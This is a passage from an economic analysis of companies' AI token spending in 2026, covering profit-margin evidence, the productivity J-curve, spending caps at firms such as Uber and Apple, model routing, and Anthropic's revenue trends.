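Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote on 30 June that profit margins showed no sign of rising outside the technology sector (Slok, 2026). Software companies can put AI into their products almost immediately, he argued, but hospitals, banks and manufacturers have to redesign their processes and satisfy regulators first. Investors were pricing shares as if the gains would take five months, and he feared they might take five years. He called companies' new interest in saving tokens "an early warning" that progress would be slow.

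Slok's chart compares profit margins within the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to Rogelberg, the chart shows that margins at the seven biggest technology companies rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those at the other 493 companies stayed near 10%. In August, Slok examined the other sectors individually and found only what looked like an ordinary cyclical recovery. Margins remained near 6% for makers of household staples and had halved since 2015 in health care. He concluded that AI was raising profits at the companies selling it but not at those buying it.

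By October his view had hardened. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Flat margins can't support a claim that strong, because most companies spend too little on AI for even a good return to show up in their margins.

A hypothetical company has $300,000 in revenue per employee and a 10% margin. If it spends $200 per employee on AI, at least as much as the typical firm in the Atlanta Fed's survey, and gets $400 of value back, its margin rises to 10.07%, a change too small to see in a chart. If it spends $2,800 per employee, the threshold for the top tenth of firms by spending, and gets twice that back, its margin rises to 10.9%. That increase would be visible in a quiet year, but changes in wages, interest rates or oil prices can easily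 have a larger effect.

Margins can also stay flat when productivity rises. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut premiums, and customers get the benefit. Slok's measure is therefore a poor measure of whether AI helps people get more done, although it is the right one for an investor who wants to know whether shares are too expensive. He has been right that profits outside technology haven't taken off.

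His comparison is also weak evidence about tokenmaxxing. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among the seven companies whose margins rose, but their rankings are not a plausible reason for the rise. Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to AI companies, and Nvidia, another of the seven, sells the chips.

*Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms* (Moore, 2026) also quotes Slok as saying that mainstream corporate America "is pulling back" on AI spending. But Ramp's customers, who are keener on technology than most companies, were still spending more on AI in October than ever before.

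Company reports contain little data on returns from AI. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* summarizes the bank's analysis of results for the second quarter of 2026, when token bills were rising sharply. Only 2% of S&P 500 companies, or about ten, quantified AI's effects. PYMNTS writes that 11% "of those" cited measurable productivity gains in areas such as programming and customer support. That would be a single company, so Goldman presumably meant 11% of the whole index, or about 55 companies.

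Median earnings rose 17% at companies that cited gains and 14% at companies that gave no figures. PYMNTS reports that the difference wasn't significant. Even a significant difference might not have meant that AI raised earnings, because companies having a good year may be more willing to boast about AI. The comparison also doesn't distinguish companies that used AI sensibly from those that urged staff to use it as much as possible.

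### The productivity J-curve

Azhar thinks the poor returns may be only the early dip in what economists call the productivity J-curve, a pattern in which productivity falls before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, who developed the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), argue that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of supporting work, such as training and new procedures, most of which official statistics don't count as output.

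Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each make 10 parts a day. One year it assigns 10 of them to redesign the production line, so the other 90 make 900 parts a day. Measured output per worker falls from 10 to 9, although nobody has become less productive, because the statistics don't count the new design as output. The next year all 100 workers go back to making parts, and the better line lets them make 1,200 a day. Measured output per worker rises by a third, from 9 to 12, but the real improvement on the old line is 20%. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

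The usual historical example is the electrification of factories. *Leading through the dip* traces the argument to a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Kahn summarizes Azhar's version, in which factories went through several stages:

1. Owners replaced gas lamps with electric ones. This saved some money, less the cost of the wiring, but didn't change how much the factory made.
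2. They replaced the central steam engine with large electric motors that turned the same drive shafts. Machines still had to stand along the shafts, and a faster section of the factory often just caused a bottleneck in the next one.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. Productivity then rose sharply.

Azhar thinks most companies are at the first or second stage with AI. An engineer who writes code twice as fast for the same number of reviewers is like the faster section of the second-stage factory. Kahn agrees and adds that the largest gains will go to companies that rethink what they sell, which is harder than redesigning how they work.

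The J-curve is a good reason not to write off AI after one bad year, but this applies only to spending that leaves something useful behind. Factory owners kept their wiring and motors, whereas a company that buys tokens keeps nothing unless its staff learn from using them or build something that lasts. Ben's idle agent leads to neither. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve*, a survey report from August, found some large companies increasing their AI spending even though they expected it to take five to six years to pay off.

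The theory's supporters disagree about where the economy is on the curve. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the "harvest phase" was starting. Three months later, Azhar used the same curve to explain why companies had gained so little from their spending. Both could be right if a few companies are far ahead of the rest. But a theory that can explain fast growth and no growth at the same time is difficult to refute. Slok wrote, "Maybe there is a J‑curve effect for AI", and then, "Maybe not" (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*).

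If the theory is correct, companies that redesigned their work around AI should become more productive than similar companies that only handed out tools. If they are no more productive after several years, the redesign was a cost rather than a hidden investment. We should also find that companies with poor returns spent heavily on training and reorganization. BCG found that most frontline users get little guidance, which suggests that many companies have barely begun to make this investment. Companies that don't make it can't expect a delayed return from it.

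The finance chiefs' forecasts offer an earlier test of the claim that revenue gains are merely late. They expected AI's effect on revenue per worker to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. If they report early in 2027 that the 2026 effect was still about 0.6%, and again expect larger gains the following year, that claim will look much weaker. A rise to 1.8% would support it, although the figure would still depend on their guesses about what AI had caused.

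### National statistics

Productivity growth doubled in 2025, before most of the surge in token spending. Baslandze and colleagues write that it isn't clear what part AI played in the doubling. Their 0.6% estimate hardly changes when they weight the companies to resemble the US economy. It would be a substantial part of an ordinary year's growth of 1.5% to 2%, so AI could have contributed noticeably if the finance chiefs are right. In October 2026, according to Slashdot, Slok still saw no signs that AI was speeding up productivity growth.

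Total economic output is even less useful for judging what companies got from tokens. In November, Slok (2026) calculated in *The Daily Spark* that AI investment had added 1.3 percentage points to US growth over three quarters, about 65% of the total. He noted that the true contribution is probably smaller because some of the equipment was imported. The figure reflects spending on data centers, their equipment and software. A new data center adds to output when a company builds it, regardless of whether customers later use it productively. In February, Moody's made a related point about public budgets, warning governments not to treat AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall" because the costs come first, according to Fortune (2026).

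Token spending is also too small to show up in national data. Anthropic's revenue comes to about $44 billion a year at the rate expected for the second quarter of 2026, and the US economy produces roughly $30 trillion. If every Anthropic customer were American, the difference between customers getting nothing for their tokens and getting back twice what they paid would be about 0.3% of annual output. A change in interest rates, immigration or energy prices could easily hide a difference that small.

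## What happened when companies limited AI spending

A company that cuts its AI spending can check whether its work suffers. This can provide evidence of what companies got for their tokens, which national statistics can't. Many companies set limits from late spring 2026 onward, and Uber's became the best known.

### Uber

Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in about four months, three times as fast as planned. Nolan describes this as the whole AI budget, while Huang and colleagues say it was the budget for two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The narrower description is probably right, since Uber also uses AI to set fares and match drivers with riders. If Uber's costs doubled every two months, roughly what the Bain consultant Jue Wang told ABC News about her clients, by April it was spending nearly five times the planned amount.

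Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, discussed the costs on a podcast in May. Nolan paraphrased him as saying that AI spending was getting "harder to justify". Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026) reports him saying that there was no proven link yet between high AI use and useful products for customers. Kahn wrote that Macdonald accepted that some workers had become more productive. He seems to have meant that Uber couldn't trace the benefit, not that there was none.

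Uber set its cap soon after those remarks, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Employees could spend $1,500 a month and ask for more, which Uber decided case by case. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, by 张 in Wallstreetcn, gives the limit as $1,500 per tool, so an engineer who used both Claude Code and Codex could spend $3,000.

A $1,500 monthly cap is loose by most companies' standards. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang and colleagues cite, only 10% of Claude Code users spend more than $30 a day, or about $630 in a month of 21 working days. The cap would therefore affect far fewer than a tenth of users at a typical company, though Uber's engineers were presumably heavier users.

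### Microsoft, Meta, AT&T and the limits that followed

Microsoft canceled many of its engineers' Claude Code licenses and moved them to its own Copilot. According to 张, some of these engineers had been using $500 to $2,000 worth of Claude Code tokens a month. Cost was probably not the only reason for the move, because Microsoft sells Copilot and benefits when its own engineers use and improve it. Microsoft also still pays for the computing behind Copilot, so it saved less than it had been spending on the canceled licenses. The cancellations are therefore poor evidence that Claude Code wasn't worth its price.

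In June, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AT&T had begun limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Meta was restricting what staff spent on tools from Anthropic and other companies. No amount was published for either limit. AT&T's limit came about two weeks after GitHub switched to metered billing, so the new prices may have prompted it. Walmart capped the use of an AI agent it had built itself.

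More limits came in the autumn. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), the consulting firm Accenture would pay for $29 of Claude use per person a month from central funds and charge the rest to project budgets. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of its funding. In October, Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100 for some teams, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). At the same time, Apple was encouraging employees to use AI more. Some of its teams have a cap of $25 a day, according to Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026).

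Most of the 50-odd companies that Huang and colleagues spoke to had a hard cap on AI spending by the end of June, but the amount varied.

| Company | Limit per employee | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | $29 a month from central funds | A project pays |
| Travel technology company | $200 a month by default | Up to tens of thousands, by role and seniority |
| US aerospace and defense manufacturer | $250 a month | Employees can ask for more |
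| Pharmaceutical company | $500 a month | $1,000 on request |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 a month for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for seniors | The manager gets an alert |
| Uber | $1,500 a month | Uber decides case by case |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | Not reported |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, about $4,200 a month | Not reported |

The pharmaceutical company's higher limit comes from 龙, in *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, a summary of the SemiAnalysis research.

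### Hard caps, soft caps and alerts

A hard cap cuts off an employee's access when they reach their spending limit. Companies usually enforce it with a gateway, a program that passes employees' requests to the AI models and records the cost of each request. Microsoft and Databricks sell gateways.

A monthly cap can stop small, useful jobs along with expensive and doubtful ones, because an engineer who reaches it early has no AI for the rest of the month. Some heavy users at the aerospace manufacturer used up their $250 in four days, with 17 working days left, and at first they couldn't ask for more. At a finance company described in Gergely Orosz's newsletter, planned limits such as $100 per user lasted three to five working days, and the executive in charge expected to raise them considerably.

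A daily cap like Apple's spreads the money out but rules out a single expensive job. One engineer at a healthcare company spent $1,400 on a long Claude Code session, as much as an Apple engineer is now allowed to spend in seven days. The finance company was discussing an alternative with Cursor, a shared pool that heavy users can draw on.

Exceptions to a spending cap can matter more than the cap itself. The travel technology company has 1,500 employees and spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. If every employee used the full default of $200 a month, that would total only $3.6 million a year. Well over half of the money must therefore go to people with larger budgets, or to uses that no personal budget covers. Although the default limits what most employees spend, the company's bill depends on how carefully someone approves the exceptions.

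With a soft cap, an employee who goes over the limit can keep working, but their manager gets an alert and talks to them. Huang and colleagues consider this the most mature approach. However, it depends on managers being able to judge whether the work was worth the money, and the alert arrives after the money is spent. Alerts are most useful for catching accidents. At an infrastructure company Orosz interviewed, a caching mistake led one person to spend about $10,000 in a week before someone noticed. Shopify's automatic cut-offs respond faster to such mistakes because they stop the spending before anyone has to review it.

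Employees also find ways around caps. Companies that subscribe to Microsoft 365 get a standard Copilot chatbot whose use doesn't count toward anyone's budget. Staff use it to draft and develop ideas, then use metered tokens on Claude or Codex for the final work. This saves the company money if the chatbot does the job well. But if a developer who costs $96 an hour spends ten minutes moving text between tools, that time costs $16, more than four times the $3.64 cost of the earlier 50-step agent task.

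### Cheaper default models

Many users never change the model their tool selects, so a company can save money by changing the default. A software company with about 2,000 employees told Orosz that this cut its costs by 30%. The travel technology company switched its default from Opus to Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, but left Opus available. At a larger software company, the tool resets to Sonnet every time it starts, so people who prefer Opus have to select it again. The aerospace manufacturer switched off Opus 4.8 altogether.

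Cutting Jellyfish's average monthly bill of $248 per engineer by 30% saves about $74. If the cheaper model's mistakes take up more than 46 minutes of that engineer's time a month, the company loses money. An e-commerce company with 2,000 developers forbids anything weaker than Opus 4.7 for coding because a small error that reaches customers could take hours to repair. An AI executive at the finance company, however, told Orosz that Opus was only a few percent better than Sonnet. Hua's study of developers who lost access to Fable found no sign of a large drop in finished work, but it couldn't rule out a drop big enough to matter.

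Companies can also lower the reasoning setting. One engineering director said his company used a high setting even for trivial tasks, and another company was telling its staff to turn it off. In Smékal's experiment, the highest setting cost nearly five times as much as the lowest, so lowering the setting could save more than changing the model.

### Model routing

A router estimates how hard each request is, then sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model. If the cheap model fails, the router may pass the request to a stronger one.

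Suppose a job costs *e* on a frontier model and *c* on a cheap one. The cheap model fails a fraction *f* of the time, and each failure costs *h* in employees' time before the frontier model redoes the job. Trying the cheap model first saves money if

c + f × (e + h) < e

If *e* is $3.64 and *c* is a fifth of that, 73 cents, the failure rate at which routing starts to lose money depends on *h*. If an automatic test catches every failure, *h* is zero and the cheap model can fail up to 80% of the time. If a developer needs ten minutes to discover each failure, *h* is $16 and the limit falls to about 15%. Routing therefore suits programming, where tests are common, better than reports, where someone has to read closely to find mistakes. Switching models halfway through a long task also costs extra, because the new model can't use the old one's cache and has to process the whole context again.

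AT&T's routing cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56%, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026), though the average saving must be smaller. AT&T was also aiming to send 60% to 70% of its requests to open-source models, up from 40%. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, tries to pick the right model for each AI system as it builds the system. Its chief AI officer, Philippe Rambach, told Nolan that a relatively cheap model is often enough. This approach avoids the router's mistakes but only works for tasks the company knows in advance.

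### Budgets tied to a project

A large US airline pays for tokens out of project budgets based on expected revenue. In 龙's example, a project expected to bring in $10 million gets $1 million for all its expenses, and the team decides how much of that to spend on tokens. Money spent on tokens can't be spent on contractors or travel, so the team has a reason to ask what the tokens are worth.

But expected revenue is a guess, and a team that wants more tokens can guess high. Security work and internal tools may bring in no revenue, so they need other funding. Accenture's version has a similar problem with shared work. One of its consultants, who used $500 to $1,000 of Claude Code a month, was building a single AI product for several clients, and it isn't obvious whose budget should pay for that.

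### The argument against limits

About half of the respondents in Orosz's 15 interviews in the spring said their companies had decided not to restrict AI spending. Most of those companies had briefly considered limits but concluded that they would be cutting costs before they knew what the tools were worth. A 50-person startup planned to raise its budget and measure the results because it feared that a cutback would end the momentum. In June, Databricks still set no limit on its engineers' AI budgets, although it sells gateways that other companies use to enforce spending limits.

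A spending cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. These may include someone like Ben, with his idle agent, but also the company's best engineers. Huang and colleagues set no limits at SemiAnalysis because, they say, the top performers there are the ones who use a lot of tokens.

JetBrains estimates that an engineer gains 10% by doubling token use, with a range of 2% to 25%, which gives a rough idea of what a company might lose by capping spending. If a $1,500 cap stops an engineer who would have spent $3,000, the company saves $1,500.

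| Gain from doubling token use | Lost output if the engineer's work is worth $15,000 a month | Lost output if it is worth $40,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $300 | $800 |
| 10% | $1,500 | $4,000 |
| 25% | $3,750 | $10,000 |

At the central estimate, capping the first engineer's spending breaks even, but capping the second's loses $2,500 a month. A single cap for everyone is most likely to be a mistake for the most valuable people, which is a good reason for the cybersecurity company to give senior staff larger budgets. The calculation assumes that the JetBrains estimate holds at spending this high, and it may not.

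The companies' own accounts are mixed on whether heavy AI spending increased output. The healthcare company that tolerated the $1,400 session told Orosz that its traffic was growing more than tenfold a year and that the same team was keeping up. Traffic is a poor measure of engineers' output, since software can often serve more users with little extra work. But the company also said that engineers had begun waiting for the product and design teams, and that senior engineers were now writing product plans themselves. At a financial technology company, some developers were spending $500 a day, and a staff engineer said the bottleneck was code review. Extra tokens there may only add to the code waiting for review, so a cap would do little harm.

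Companies can also limit spending too strictly. One games studio hadn't rolled out Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive. A developer whose work is worth $15,000 a month would have to get only 1.3% more done to cover that.

Waiting to set a limit makes sense if the company uses the time to find out what it gets from the tokens. One manager planned to let people experiment, report spending and results every month, and step in when spending rose without better results. Many companies without limits were only starting to measure anything.

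### Output before and after a cap

No company appears to have published measurements of its output before and after a cap. The accounts of the limits at Uber, Microsoft, Meta, AT&T, Apple and Accenture describe what the companies spent or allowed, but not whether employees got less done. The 30% saving from the cheaper default model was also reported without a measure of output.

Uber probably has the records to estimate how the cap affected engineers' output. It could measure how output changed after the cap among engineers who had been spending more than $1,500 a month, then subtract the change among engineers who had been spending slightly less. Hua used this method to study the loss of Fable. Uber would need to group engineers by several months of past spending, because someone who had one unusually expensive month would probably have spent less the next month anyway. It would also have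 to keep engineers with exceptions in the higher-spending group, since it presumably gave exceptions to those with the strongest case.

### Spending after July

Companies' spending on AI kept rising in the second half of 2026, but more slowly than in the spring. In June, an early investor in Anthropic had told Axios that customers' growing attention to their bills was a risk worth monitoring (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

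| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, in both dollars and percentage terms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This was the first full quarter after Uber and others set their limits.

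The limits may have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth, but there are other explanations. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, though without them revenue would still have grown only about 52%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames strong competition from OpenAI and users' dislike of several Opus models, and mentions claims that use dips in the third quarter. Customers who moved to OpenAI would have slowed Anthropic's growth without cutting their own AI spending.

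Growth then picked up. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a year, was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, Ehsan (2026) calculated from the filings that the run rate reached about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. It rose by an average of about $6 billion a month from May to September and by $10 billion in October.

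Anthropic calculates the figure as

run rate = 13 × usage fees in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The 28-day September period included Labor Day, and losing one of its 20 working days could account for up to five points of October's 14% rise. Even without them, October's growth would have been close to the summer's 11% a month.

Broad cutbacks by businesses would have shown up quickly in Anthropic's revenue. Usage fees from business customers made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and many contracts let customers reduce their use with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum, but in June it was under contract to deliver only $10.8 billion of work, or about two months of revenue at the third quarter's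 rate.

New customers don't account for all the growth either. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Most of that increase probably came before the limits, though, and the figure includes companies that run their own products on Claude. The five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and about 250 have each spent at least $10 million in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Hundreds of companies could therefore have cut their employees' budgets without much effect on total revenue.

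Ramp's billing records show slower growth. Its customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October, while Anthropic's run rate rose 14%. That 0.5% figure is provisional, and Ramp's customers are all American businesses, while Anthropic also sells to consumers and foreign companies. Both sources could be right if large companies and foreign customers provided most of the growth. The fall in engineering teams' spending since the summer is the best sign of a cutback where tokenmaxxing had been common, though lower prices could have caused it as easily as spending caps.

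Surveys give the impression of a much bigger retreat, but companies that scale back or redesign their AI plans aren't necessarily spending less. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89% of organizations had scaled back their AI plans or had to redesign them because of token costs. Kelly's headline mentions only the scaling back. A company that planned to triple its spending but only doubled it has scaled back its plans, and one that moved a chatbot to a cheaper model has redesigned them, even if its total spending didn't fall.

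Revenue at the big cloud providers adds little evidence about the effect of spending limits. In the third quarter it rose 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 103% at Google's, but both rent computing power to Anthropic, so their revenue includes AI companies' own spending on computing power. Anthropic's figures stop at the end of October, too early to include the further cuts Apple was planning.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

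Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

A company's bill is the product of three things:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

The bill rises if token use grows faster than the price per token falls. Agents alone can cause this. Bai and colleagues measured a 1,200-fold jump in tokens between chats and agents, and prices falling 13-fold a year would take almost three years to offset it.

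Many engineers also switch to the newest model, which can cost more per token than the one before it, whereas Epoch's estimate applies to a fixed score. Claude Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus, according to TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing*. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per token halved between March and late October, a decline of roughly threefold a year. Although Epoch measures the cost of an answer and Ramp the cost of a token, the gap between the two rates suggests that companies used much of the progress to get better models rather than lower their bills.

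Falling prices also loosen a cap set in dollars. At the average prices Ramp's customers paid, Uber's $1,500 would have bought 1.3 billion tokens in March and 2.7 billion in late October. Apple's old $300 a day would have bought about 260 million tokens in March, and its reduced $200 would have bought about 360 million in late October. Apple's engineers may use models that are more expensive than the average, but a company can cut its spending limit by a third and still let its staff use more AI than in March.
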